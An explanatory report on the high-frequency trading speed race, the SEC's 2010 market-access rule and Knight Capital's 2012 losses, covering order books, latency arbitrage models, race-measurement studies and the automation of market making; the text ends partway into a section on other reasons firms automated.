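# The trading speed race, Knight Capital and the SEC market-access rule

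## How does an order reach a stock exchange, and who answers for it?

The trading speed race is a competition among financial firms to react first to changes in market prices. It began in the 2000s, as computers replaced people in US stock trading. During those years, some brokers let their customers' software send orders straight to an exchange, with no checks for mistakes along the way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, banned that practice in November 2010 through Rule 15c3-5, known as the market-access rule. Twenty-one months later, Knight Capital, a large broker and trading firm already subject to the rule, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading.

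This automation was recent and quick. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) tracks it using data on shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where people on a trading floor handled most orders until October 2006. In January 2005 the exchange took 10.1 seconds on average to execute a small order that could trade at once; by October 2009 it took 0.7 seconds. Over roughly the same years, the number of trades per day in these stocks rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. The NYSE's portion of that trading fell from 79 percent to 25 percent because competing electronic venues took the rest.

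### The order book

An electronic exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the orders waiting to trade. The two basic types of order, as SEC staff explained in 2021, are limit orders and market orders. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price yet. A market order trades immediately at the best price on offer.

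Here is a small invented book for one stock, at ten o'clock in the morning:

| Side | Price | Shares | Arrived | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 600 | 9:58:10 | Firm E |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 | 9:59:40 | Firm D |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 | 9:59:05 | Firm A |
| Buy | $10.00 | 400 | 9:59:05 | Firm A |
| Buy | $10.00 | 100 | 9:59:20 | Firm B |
| Buy | $9.99 | 600 | 9:57:00 | Firm C |

Suppose a market order to sell 450 shares arrives. The exchange ranks the waiting buyers by price, then by time of arrival, a system called price-time priority. Firm A therefore buys 400 shares at $10.00 and Firm B buys the other 50. Firm C has waited longest but gets nothing, because its price is a cent lower. Many exchanges also accept hidden orders, which generally rank behind visible orders at the same price.

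Next, a market order to buy 600 shares arrives. It takes 300 shares from Firm A and 200 from Firm D at $10.02, and the last 100 from Firm E at $10.03. The order has used up the cheapest shares and pushed up the price the buyer pays for the rest.

The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept. It was two cents when the example began ($10.02 less $10.00) and three cents after the second order. Firm A, which had posted prices on both sides, is a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and to sell and earns the gap between its two prices. In the example it bought 400 shares at $10.00 and sold 300 of them at $10.02, for a profit of $6. It still holds the other 100 shares, and their price may fall before it finds a buyer.

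The spread exists partly to compensate the market maker for that leftover risk and for its losses to traders who know something it does not. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of how trading rules have changed, traces the second reason to a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, in which a dealer sets its two prices knowing that some of its counterparties are better informed. Many exchanges give market makers a second source of income by paying a small rebate to the owner of a waiting order when it trades. They charge whoever trades against it a fee, which SEC rules cap at 0.3 cents a share.

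### Latency and high-frequency trading

Latency is the time from a market event, such as a trade or a new quote, until a firm's order responding to it reaches the exchange. In that time, news of the event travels to the firm, the firm's software computes a response, and the order travels back.

Traders can pay to shorten each stage. In 2010 the public could follow the best prices from all venues through a consolidated data feed, but combining the quotes took an average of 5.892 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) for Nasdaq-listed stocks. Exchanges also sold their own feeds directly, and these skipped the combining step. Many exchanges rented out space for customers' servers close to the exchange's matching computer, an arrangement called co-location. Some had cut their average response time below one millisecond, and the fastest traders were measuring time in microseconds (millionths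 of a second).

High-frequency trading is automated trading that relies on very low latency and holds positions briefly. The SEC noted in 2010 that the term had no settled definition, but that the firms involved usually used co-location and direct data feeds, cancelled many of their orders soon after sending them, and tried to end the day with almost no open positions. Estimates of their share of US stock trading volume varied widely but were typically half or more. Much of this trading was market making by a new kind of firm. A firm that posts many buy and sell orders at different prices might cancel 90 percent or more of them, often within a second, because its posted prices become out of date when news arrives, and a faster rival can trade against them before the firm cancels them. Traders call this sniping.

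### From investor to exchange

A pension fund might want to buy 50,000 shares of the stock in the example. The whole book held only 1,100 shares for sale, so a single market order would have bought all of them at rising prices and left most of the purchase unfilled. The fund gives the order to a broker-dealer, a firm registered with the SEC to trade securities for customers, for itself or both. The broker-dealer's software splits the fund's order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders, perhaps 200 of 250 shares each, and sends them out over the day.

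A program called a router chooses which of many venues each child order goes to. In September 2009, registered exchanges handled 63.8 percent of US share volume, and no single exchange handled more than 19.4 percent. The rest of the volume traded on alternative trading systems (venues that match orders without registering as exchanges) or inside broker-dealers that filled customers' orders themselves. Federal rules also cause orders to move between venues because, with some exceptions, a venue may not execute a trade at a worse price than one that another automated venue is publicly displaying.

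When a child order trades, the venue reports the trade back, and the broker-dealer's system subtracts those shares from what the parent still needs. An exchange receives each child as an ordinary order, so the broker-dealer's software must keep this count correctly and stop once the parent is complete. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's router received parent orders from other parts of the firm's trading platform and sent child orders to outside venues, with the number of child orders depending on the shares available.

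Algorithms that split a big investor's order and feed it into the market over time are a form of automated trading, but they are separate from the speed race. SEC staff (2014) argued in a review of research that such algorithms should not be classed as high-frequency trading.

An individual's order to buy 100 shares through a retail broker usually takes a shorter route and may never reach an exchange. The SEC reviewed the routing reports of eight broker-dealers with many such customers and found that nearly all of their customers' market orders went to off-exchange market makers, which typically paid the broker 0.1 cent a share or less for them.

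### Whose order is it?

The pension fund could not have joined the exchange and sent the orders itself. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a national exchange to refuse membership to any firm that is not a registered broker-dealer, and to admit any registered broker-dealer that qualifies. Non-members send their orders through a member.

Orders therefore arrive under a member's name. The market assigns each member a code, usually a market participant identifier, and all the broker-dealer's orders carry it, including those that begin with a customer. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the release that adopted the market-access rule, the SEC stated that the broker-dealer is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whether the firm is trading for itself, carrying out a customer's instructions, or lending the customer its code. The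 principle was older than the rule, and the SEC cited a 1989 NYSE memo and a 1998 notice from the brokers' self-regulatory body of the time.

Alternative trading systems are a partial exception. Most of their subscribers are broker-dealers, but the law does not require them to be, so a fund can sometimes subscribe and send orders directly. The operator must be a registered broker-dealer, and the 2010 rule made it responsible for checking orders from subscribers who are not broker-dealers.

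Market access is the ability to send orders directly to an exchange or alternative trading system. The SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, identifies three groups that have it: exchange members, broker-dealers that subscribe to an alternative trading system, and operators of such systems with subscribers who are not broker-dealers. A firm that trades only its own money on an exchange has market access, as does one that serves hedge funds.

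### Three ways to use a broker's identifier

A broker-dealer remains responsible for orders sent under its identifier, even when someone else controls them. For example, a hedge fund whose software automatically chooses what to buy and sell may trade using a broker-dealer's identifier. The fund's orders can reach the exchange by three routes.

- **Direct market access:** fund → broker-dealer's trading systems → exchange. The fund chooses the order, but the order passes through the broker-dealer's computers, where a pre-trade control (an automated check that can block an order before it reaches the market) can stop it.
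- **Sponsored access:** fund → exchange, sometimes by way of an outside technology company. The order bypasses the broker-dealer's trading systems. Checks may still exist, for instance in the outside company's software.
- **Unfiltered access:** fund → exchange, with no pre-trade controls anywhere along the way. This is the form of sponsored access that traders also called naked access.

The exchange sees the same identifier in each case. With unfiltered access, the broker-dealer might not know what the fund was doing in its name until after the trades, but it was still responsible for them. The SEC believed that some broker-dealers simply relied on customers' assurances that the customers had their own controls.

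### Who oversees whom

The SEC, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversee this chain. The SEC, at the top, writes rules for broker-dealers and exchanges, reviews the rule changes that exchanges propose, and brings cases against firms that break the law. The exchanges are businesses, but each is also responsible for regulating its own members and can cancel trades that are clearly mistakes. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, makes and enforces rules for its member broker-dealers and collects reports of trades that happen away from the exchanges.

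One firm can answer to all three, as Knight did. It was registered with the SEC, belonged to FINRA, and sent orders to exchanges under their rules. The hedge fund in the example may not answer to any of them as a broker would, so the regulators' access rules apply to the member whose identifier the fund uses.

An exchange's rules also apply only to its own market. In January 2010 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that required brokers to have controls if they offered customers direct or sponsored access to Nasdaq. If a broker sent the same customer's orders to another exchange, that exchange's rules would have applied instead. The SEC wanted one standard for every venue and proposed its own rule that same month.

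### The order of events

- **January 26, 2010:** The *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, published the SEC's proposal for the market-access rule.
- **May 6, 2010:** US stock and futures prices fell more than 5 percent in a matter of minutes and recovered shortly afterwards. The proposal was by then more than three months old.
- **November 3, 2010:** The SEC adopted the rule, citing the May plunge as an example of how fast prices could now move across markets. The rule took effect on January 14, 2011, with time allowed for firms to comply.
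- **July 14, 2011:** Broker-dealers had to comply with most of the rule. Two weeks earlier the SEC, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011), had postponed two parts of it, after industry groups asked for more time to build the systems.
- **November 30, 2011:** The postponed parts came due: the limits on the total financial exposure a firm or customer may take on, and all the requirements for bonds and other fixed-income securities.
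- **August 1, 2012:** Knight's router sent millions of unintended orders. The whole rule had applied to the firm for eight months.
- **October 16, 2013:** The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges of violating the rule, the agency's first enforcement action under it.

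## Why did trading firms compete on speed?

Because of sniping, a market maker that reacts to news more slowly than its rivals loses money on the prices it has posted, so its speed matters only relative to theirs. In 1975, an ordinary investor's order took several minutes to an hour to travel from a branch office to the exchange floor, according to a 1994 SEC report quoted in *The Need For Speed*, by the think tank Third Way. A firm that could respond in one second would have beaten everyone then but would lose every time today.

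Firms therefore kept spending to stay ahead of one another. In the best-known explanation, *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) traced this spending to the way exchanges process orders.

### How one piece of news starts a race

The invented stock in the order book above is worth $10.01, and Firm A offers to buy it at $10.00 and sell it at $10.02.

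1. A related price jumps, perhaps a future on an index that includes the stock, and the stock is now worth $10.06. Every firm that watches the feed learns this at the same moment.
2. Firm A's offer to sell at $10.02 is now a stale quote, four cents too low. Firm A sends a message to cancel it.
3. Every other fast firm sends an order to buy at $10.02, hoping to resell at about $10.06.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If Firm A's message is first, nobody trades. If a rival's is first, Firm A loses four cents a share, and the other rivals get nothing.

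Suppose ten firms have identical equipment, and news raises the value of a stock that Firm A is still offering at the old price. Firm A sends a message to cancel its offer while the other nine send messages to buy, so its cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Better judgment would not help Firm A, because everyone already knows the new value. In Glosten and Milgrom's older theory, dealers lost money to people with private information. Budish and colleagues showed that dealers also lose money on public information, because an exchange that handles messages one at a time must put one firm first, even when all of them react at once.

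### The size of the prize

In the simplest version of the model, a market maker quotes one share on each side, investors arrive at random to buy or sell that share, and any firm can pay the same hourly cost to be fast. Competition then settles the spread and the number of fast firms together:

λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E[J − s/2 | J > s/2] = N × c

- λ_invest is the number of investor trades per hour, and s/2 is half the spread, which each investor pays the market maker.
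- λ_jump is the number of jumps in value per hour, and J is the size of a jump.
- Pr(J > s/2) is the chance that a jump is big enough to make sniping profitable, and the E term is the average profit when it is.
- N is the number of fast firms, and c is what each spends on speed per hour.

The left side is the market maker's revenue from investors, the middle is the total that snipers can gain from stale quotes, and the right side is what all the firms together spend on speed. In equilibrium the three amounts are equal.

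Suppose investors make 100 trades an hour and the value jumps by $0.05 25 times an hour. If the half-spread is h, hourly revenue is 100h and the sniping prize is 25(0.05 − h). Setting them equal gives 125h = 1.25, so h is $0.01 and the full spread is two cents, the same as Firm A's. The prize is then 25 × $0.04, or $1 an hour. If speed costs each firm $0.10 an hour, ten firms can afford to race.

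No firm wants to change places because each one breaks even. Firm A collects $1.00 an hour from investors, loses an average of $0.90 to the snipers, who win nine of every ten races, and pays $0.10 for speed. Each of the nine snipers wins a tenth of the prize, $0.10, and spends it on speed. If Firm A charged a half-spread of only half a cent, it would collect $0.50 and lose about $1.01 to snipers, so it would do better to stop quoting and snipe. If it charged one and a half cents, it would make a profit, but a rival would undercut it.

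The equation does not include latency, so if all ten firms moved from milliseconds to microseconds together, the spread and the prize would stay the same. Cheaper technology does not shrink the prize either, as this table of variations on the example shows.

| Conditions | Half-spread | Prize and speed spending, per hour | Firms racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trades, 25 jumps, speed costs $0.10 | $0.010 | $1.00 | 10 |
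| Speed costs $0.05 | $0.010 | $1.00 | 20 |
| Jumps double to 50 | $0.017 | $1.67 | about 17 |
| Investor trades double to 200 | $0.006 | $1.11 | 11 |

When the price of speed halves, twice as many firms spend half as much each. Volatility and trading volume set the amount at stake.

The ten firms would all gain from a truce in which none of them paid for speed, because each would still win its share of races and keep $0.10 an hour. But a single firm that broke the truce would pay $0.10, win nearly every race and collect almost the whole $1. The others would then have to buy the same equipment or give up. Aldridge describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

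Investors with large orders pay more than the two-cent spread on some of their shares. Suppose only 20 of the 100 hourly investors want a second share. A market maker who quotes a second share earns the half-spread, h, on it 20 times an hour, but snipers take it on all 25 jumps. The equation becomes 20h = 25(0.05 − h), so the half-spread for the second share is almost $0.028. Sniping therefore widens the spread and also thins the order book, which matters most to large buyers such as the pension fund with 50,000 shares to buy.

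The model leaves out other reasons for the spread. Real market makers also face better-informed traders, hold unwanted shares and pay staff, so the speed race cannot explain all of an actual spread. The model also makes the strong assumption that firms can enter freely on equal terms, which is why its firms earn nothing from winning races.

### Chicago and New York

Budish and colleagues tested the idea on two products that follow the same index of 500 large US companies: the S&P 500 future, which trades in Chicago, and SPY, an exchange-traded fund whose shares trade on the New York exchanges. The two prices move almost together over a minute, but not over a few milliseconds. In one of their examples, at 1:51:39.590 p.m., the future had just jumped by about 2.5 index points and the fund had not yet followed. A trader could buy the fund, sell the future and collect the difference.

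*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015), a summary of the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit on each one held steady. The number of gaps varied from year to year, mostly with how much the market was moving, which the model also predicts. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth roughly $75 million a year, but they studied an unusually active pair of products, so the figure is a poor guide to the market as a whole.

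*On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (Kuhle, 2022) explains the gaps differently. A large investor splits a buy order between Chicago and New York, and the two halves arrive at different times. A fast firm sees the first half trade in Chicago, infers that the second is on its way, and buys in New York ahead of it. On this account, the investor's own order causes the price jump in Chicago, and the investor pays more for the second half.

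Kuhle considered an investor in Albany, New York, whose messages take an average of 51 milliseconds to reach New York City and 103 to reach Chicago, with wide variation. A fast firm needs about 4 milliseconds to carry news from one city to the other. If the investor sends both halves of an order at once, a fast firm can react to the first half and reach the other city before the second half in 96 percent of cases. Investors would also rather reveal their trading first in Chicago, where the market is larger and the price moves less, so they delay the New York half. In his calculation, about 98 percent of such orders then reach Chicago first. Budish and colleagues had found that 88.56 percent of the price gaps between the two cities began with a move in Chicago.

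That match is suggestive, but the calculation assumes an investor with a poor connection. A fund using a broker with computers beside both exchanges would face much smaller differences in arrival time. Other price jumps don't come from an investor's order. When the government publishes inflation figures, for example, the prices of both products should move, and the slower one is stale until it does. The two accounts probably describe different races. They disagree about the remedy, since Kuhle would let investors set the exact time at which an order takes effect, but in both the first firm to arrive makes the profit.

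### Cables, towers and unreliable links

Firms that wanted to win this trade had to send prices between the two cities faster. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a $300 million fiber-optic cable from Chicago to New York. It ran nearly straight, while older cables followed railroad lines and went around mountains. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) reports that it cut the round trip by 3 milliseconds, and Budish and colleagues give the times as 16 milliseconds before and 13 after. By their estimate, the cable cost as much as the whole futures-and-fund trade earned in four years, though traders could use it for many other products.

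The cable's lead did not last. Light travels about a third more slowly through glass than through air, so a chain of microwave towers can carry a signal faster than any cable over the same route. Budish and colleagues list successive microwave round trips of about 10, 9, 8.5 and 8.1 milliseconds. Light needs roughly 8 milliseconds for the round trip, so by then traders were paying to save tenths of a millisecond.

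Microwave links are slightly faster than fiber but less reliable. Karzand and Varshney (2015), in *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading*, modeled why traders accept this tradeoff. In the model, two firms receive the same buy or sell signal over noisy links. Each can act early on a partial message or wait for more of it and make fewer mistakes. The first to act gains V dollars if it has read the message correctly and loses V if it has not, and the other gets nothing. If the first firm misreads the message with probability p, its expected gain is V × (1 − 2p), before costs. A firm that acts first with a 10 percent chance of error therefore earns 80 percent of V on average, while a firm with a perfect but slightly slower link earns nothing.

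The model also helps explain why few firms would remain in the race after several rounds of spending. When one firm has a better or cheaper link than the other, the weaker firm's best choice is not to compete. With equal links, the two either tie or settle into a pattern in which one of them wins. The model has only two firms and two messages, and Karzand and Varshney call it a first step.

### Counting races in London

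For years nobody could say how common these races were, because an exchange's ordinary data records only changes to the order book. It omits firms that try to snipe but arrive too late, and market makers whose cancellations fail. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used data that included these failed attempts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three had worked on the study, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange in the 350 largest UK stocks for nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. After dropping one corrupted day, the study covered 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to firms whose messages arrived too late.

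A single clock stamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network. Beyond that point a firm can do nothing more to speed its message up, so the edge works as a finish line. The researchers counted a race when messages met four conditions:

- At least two different participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- Some tried to trade and others to cancel, or all of them tried to trade.
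- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They all acted at the "same time".

The last condition required judgment because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant. The researchers chose a cautious baseline and repeated the analysis with windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds.

In the 100 largest stocks they found an average of 537 races per stock per day, or about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. At that scale the exchange's computers affect who wins, because messages enter through parallel gateways whose processing times vary slightly. In about 4 percent of races, the exchange processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived slightly after the loser's. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, or 44 percent when they used the widest time window to define a race.

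Each race was worth only about £2, a bit more than half a tick (the smallest amount by which a price can change). In about a fifth of races, the winner had a loss one second later. The winnings from all the UK races still added up to about £60 million a year.

The three busiest firms won about 55 percent of races, and the six busiest won 82 percent. Those six also had 87 percent of the losses, because they entered nearly every race. They did about 80 percent of the sniping but owned only 42 percent of the quotes that snipers hit.

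This does not fit the original model, in which fast firms post all the quotes and race one another. Aquilina and colleagues showed that a slower firm can also post quotes in equilibrium. In the example above, a slow market maker would lose every race, which would cost it $1.00 an hour, but it would save the $0.10 that speed costs. It would still collect $1.00 from investors, so it would break even at the same two-cent spread.

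Market makers who expect to lose these races charge everybody a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the cost at 0.53 basis points of trading outside races, where a basis point is one hundredth of a percent. That is 53 pence on a £10,000 trade, or £53,000 on £1 billion of trades. The effective spread, a measure of what investors actually paid to trade, averaged just over 3 basis points, so trading would be about 17 percent cheaper without sniping if market makers passed on the whole saving.

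The worldwide estimate is weaker because it relies on nine weeks of data from one country. The researchers applied the London relationship between race profits, volume and volatility to other stock markets and arrived at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the window. But the figure leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and options, so the total across all markets could be higher.

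The study used London data to measure the prize, but it did not measure how much firms spend on speed. The two amounts are equal in the simple model. If a few firms have advantages that newcomers cannot buy, however, those firms keep part of the prize as profit. Aquilina and colleagues think some firms have such advantages, and that these firms have a strong incentive to defend the present system.

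### From microseconds to nanoseconds

A margin of 5 microseconds depends on how quickly a firm's co-located computers read the data feed and send a reply, not on the towers between cities. Some firms moved trading rules out of software and into specialized chips, whose circuits carry out the steps directly. Aquilina and colleagues also mention undersea cables and firms buying real estate next to exchanges and even space on their rooftops. In April 2021 the press reported plans for dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia. By then traders were measuring some of their times in nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

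*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examined more than a year of market data for the Nasdaq-100 future on the CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and found that receiving systems have come close to the limits of the data feed. During bursts of activity, the exchange can process successive transactions less than a microsecond apart, but it publishes them in packets about 7.5 microseconds apart. A receiver that finishes each packet within that time does not fall behind.

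A program that processes packets more slowly than they arrive quickly falls behind. If it takes 16 microseconds per packet and ten packets arrive 7.5 microseconds apart, it finishes the tenth 92.5 microseconds after that packet arrives. A firm that is slightly too slow in calm trading can therefore be far too late in a burst, when prices are moving and quotes are most likely to be stale.

Maciejewski's trading software took about 7 microseconds to update its copy of the order book in one configuration and about 1 microsecond in another. Both keep up with the feed, but the 6-microsecond difference would have been enough to decide many of the London races of 2015. The two markets use different systems, however, so the comparison is only rough. He did not measure profits, and he does not settle why orders reach the exchange so close together.

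### One stock, many exchanges

Races also happen when the same stock trades in several places. By 2021 the United States had 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 alternative venues. When the price changes on one of them, quotes on all the others can become out of date, and a market maker with quotes on ten exchanges has to send ten messages to change or cancel them before its rivals trade at the old prices.

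Rule 611, the order protection rule the SEC adopted in 2005, tied these venues together. It requires each venue to maintain written policies reasonably designed to prevent trades at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The price it protects, called a "protected quotation", is generally the best one on an exchange that others can reach immediately. An exchange's computers must therefore track every other exchange's prices, and brokers need a way to reach those exchanges.

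The rule was meant to reward people who post good prices by stopping others from trading at worse prices elsewhere. It also meant that an exchange with hardly any business could oblige brokers to connect to it by displaying the best price in some stock. More exchanges gave firms more quotes to protect or snipe and more connections to speed up.

The SEC now agrees with part of this criticism. On June 11, 2026, it proposed to rescind Rule 611, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). The agency argued that the rule had raised costs and encouraged a proliferation of exchanges and complicated order types, and that brokers' routing technology and their duty to seek the best available price for customers now served the same purpose. It also thought that rescission might weaken the incentive for exchanges to use price-time priority, the ranking that rewards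 early arrival. The proposal would also remove Rule 610(e), which requires exchanges to discourage members from posting a bid equal to or higher than another exchange's offer, and would edit the market-access rule's references to protected quotations. The comment deadline is August 17, 2026. Rule 611 stays in force unless the agency adopts a final rule to remove it.

Rescinding Rule 611 might not slow the race. Sidley, a law firm, doubts that it would necessarily reduce the number of venues or the cost of reaching them, because brokers would still have to search carefully for good prices for their customers. Ending Rule 610(e) might even give firms new reasons to race. If one exchange shows a bid of $10.00 while another offers shares at $9.99, the first firm to buy at $9.99 and sell at $10.00 can make a penny a share, unless fees consume it. The best evidence on races also comes from markets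 that Rule 611 doesn't cover. The rule covers US stocks, not the S&P 500 future in Chicago, and it never applied to the London exchange, where firms raced about once a minute in each large stock.

### Did faster trading also make trading cheaper?

Defenders of high-frequency trading make the strong counterargument that investors pay less to trade than they did when people ran the market. Aldridge cites a 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues in which algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. The study is persuasive because the NYSE began updating its quotes automatically in 2003, a few stocks at a time, so the researchers could compare stocks that had changed with those that had not yet changed. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* lists more studies with favorable findings. Prices reflected market-wide news faster on days when high-frequency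 traders were more active, and other studies linked fast trading to lower short-term volatility and fewer arbitrage opportunities. Some of these findings are correlations, and fast firms may prefer to trade on days when markets work well.

Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading brought clear improvements overall, but they point out that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the Chicago cable and the microwave towers. US exchanges also switched from fractions of a dollar to cents in 2001, which allowed narrower spreads regardless of trading speed. So the savings from replacing slow manual markets with computers do not show that investors gained from the later spending to save microseconds. The timing does not prove that investors failed to gain either, since spreads of a cent or two have little room to fall.

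The historical fall in costs does not refute Budish and colleagues' narrower claim. They compare today's electronic market with an equally electronic one that handles orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second. Computers would still set the quotes and most of the savings from automation would remain, but arriving a few microseconds earlier would rarely be worth paying for.

The London records support the part of this argument they can test. Outside races, posting quotes earned a modest profit on average, but in races it lost money for the fastest firms as well as the slower ones. Market makers were therefore using their earnings from ordinary trades to cover their losses to snipers.

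## Did the speed race force firms to take people out of trading decisions?

By the late 2000s, Aldridge notes, high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues. Their programs set prices, posted quotes and cancelled them without a person approving each step. A common explanation is that once one firm let its software trade alone, its rivals had to do the same or lose. This fits the late 2000s well but the years before 2005 less well, because firms were already automating while the largest US exchange still took seconds to execute an order.

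### The reaction-time argument

*The Volume Clock*, a paper on high-frequency trading, argues briefly that firms trading at such high frequency must automate their search for opportunities, their risk control and their execution. The longer argument has four steps.

1. When news makes a quote stale, the first message to reach the exchange wins.
2. Rivals' software responds in less time than a person needs to notice the news.
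3. A firm that has a person approve each order therefore loses every race.
4. To cover its losses it must charge a wider spread. Investors then trade with its rivals, and the firm has to automate or leave.

A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on. A trader needs longer to read a price, judge it and approve an order.

The table below compares that allowance with market speeds. The NYSE times come from the SEC. The Nasdaq time comes from research by Joel Hasbrouck and Gideon Saar, cited in *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers* (Menkveld, 2010). The Swedish times come from *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017).

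| Date | What the time measures | Time | Compared with a quarter of a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Average time for the NYSE to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 40 times longer |
| 2007–2008 | Traders' response to an event on Nasdaq | 2–3 milliseconds | About 100 times shorter |
| October 2009 | Average time for the NYSE to execute a small order | 0.7 seconds | Almost 3 times longer |
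| 2010 | Fastest firm's response in Swedish stocks | 62 microseconds | About 4,000 times shorter |
| 2014 | Fastest firm's response in Swedish stocks | 10 microseconds | 25,000 times shorter |

The rows do not form a single trend, because the NYSE rows show the exchange's average time to fill an order and the others show how fast traders could respond. When an exchange took ten seconds to fill an order, an extra quarter of a second for a person's approval mattered little. Electronic venues were faster, so traders who needed a person's approval fell behind there sooner. By 2007 or 2008, nobody who approved orders by hand could expect to win a race on Nasdaq.

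The fourth step is the weakest, because losing every race does not necessarily ruin a market maker. In the simple model of the race, a slow market maker still breaks even. It loses the same amount to a sniper whether its cancellation arrives ten microseconds or a second late.

Price-time priority, however, creates another problem for human traders. When the price moves, programs fill the front of the line at the new price almost at once, and a person's order joins the back. That order trades only when someone sells or buys enough shares to reach it, which tends to happen when the price is about to move further. The argument that the speed race forced firms to take people out of trading decisions is therefore strong for market makers in busy stocks, and strongest for snipers, who earn nothing if they arrive late.

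### Getco and the new market makers

Stephen Schuler and Daniel Tierney, two former floor traders in Chicago, founded Getco in 1999. On a trading floor, a market maker called out prices to buy and sell and kept track of what he had bought and sold. Getco's programs did this on electronic markets. By 2009 the firm was one of the largest market makers in US stocks. From 2010 it was also one of the NYSE's designated market makers, which the exchange appoints to keep quotes available in particular stocks. It merged with Knight in 2013.

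Getco started eleven years before the Chicago–New York cable opened, when people still handled most NYSE orders. Its founders chose software because they saw a business in it. The traders who later had to compete with Getco were the ones under pressure to automate.

Getco also invested in trading venues that suited it. Menkveld reports that it put money into two fast electronic ones, BATS in the United States and Chi-X in Europe. In 2011 it told the UK's competition authority that if mergers reduced competition among exchanges, it could launch another platform or back someone else's.

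Chi-X opened in April 2007 and competed with Euronext, the main exchange for Dutch stocks. Menkveld obtained records from both markets that identified each trader by an anonymous code. In its first months Chi-X handled 1 or 2 percent of trades. Its share rose above 10 percent when one high-frequency trader, whom Menkveld did not name, began trading on both markets. The spread fell by about half at the same time.

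The published version of *High Frequency Trading and The New-Market Makers* (Menkveld, 2013) reports that this firm took part in 8.1 percent of trades on the older market and 64.4 percent on the new one. In four out of five of its trades, someone else traded against a quote it had posted. According to the earlier draft, the firm earned an average of €1.55 per trade from the spread, after fees, and lost €0.68 on the shares it was holding when prices moved, leaving about €0.87 per trade.

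Prices also tended to be lower when the firm held shares and higher when it had sold shares it did not own. Economists had long expected this pattern with human dealers, whose job the software was now doing in two markets at once. Dealers lower their prices to sell unwanted shares and raise them to buy shares back.

Trading in two markets favored software over people for reasons that had little to do with microseconds. Menkveld argues that when people did the trading, checking prices elsewhere was difficult, so trading stayed in one place. For example, a trader could miss a deal while asking for prices by phone. A computer can check another market's prices with almost no difficulty. A market maker who wanted to quote on both Euronext and Chi-X therefore had a good reason to use software even if no rival was faster.

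The study covers one firm's entry into one new market, so it cannot prove that the firm caused the narrower spread. Menkveld thinks the profits may have been a reward for risk, because the firm paid for its technology before anyone knew whether Chi-X would survive. The London Stock Exchange had tried to compete with Euronext in 2004 and failed.

### Profit went to the fastest

Baron and colleagues measured how much speed was worth to firms that had already automated. The Swedish financial regulator gave them records of every trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014, with the traders' names, and they identified 16 high-frequency trading firms. They measured a firm's latency as the time between someone trading against one of its waiting orders and the firm next trading against someone else's order in the same stock on the same venue. They estimated the firm's best speed each month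 from the fastest one in a thousand of these responses.

Speed rank mattered much more than speed itself. After adjusting for differences in how firms traded, Baron and colleagues estimated these average daily revenues:

| Speed rank in a given month | Revenue per day (Swedish kronor) | About, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the five fastest | 10,894 | $1,400 |
| Second to fifth fastest | 26,345 | $3,400 |
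| Fastest | 50,984 | $6,500 |

Once the researchers accounted for rank, a firm's latency in microseconds no longer had a statistically significant effect on its revenue. The fastest firms earned more because they reached more of the good trades first, as Budish and colleagues' model predicts, not because they earned more on each krona they traded.

Fast firms might perform better because they are better run, so Baron and colleagues also looked at two occasions, in 2011 and 2012, when the Stockholm exchange sold faster connections to co-located firms. The three firms that moved up the speed ranking improved more on every measure of performance than the four that moved down. With only seven firms, they call this result suggestive. They kept their main conclusions in the version published in 2019. An earlier study of S&P 500 futures in Chicago, by Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2011), also found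 that the fastest firms earned the most and that newcomers were more likely to underperform and leave.

These results explain why one automated firm would pay to be faster than another. They do not show that machines beat people, because no firm in the Swedish sample traded by hand.

### Cheaper labor, smaller price steps and electronic exchanges

Firms had at least three other reasons to automate, and each was already at work by 2003.

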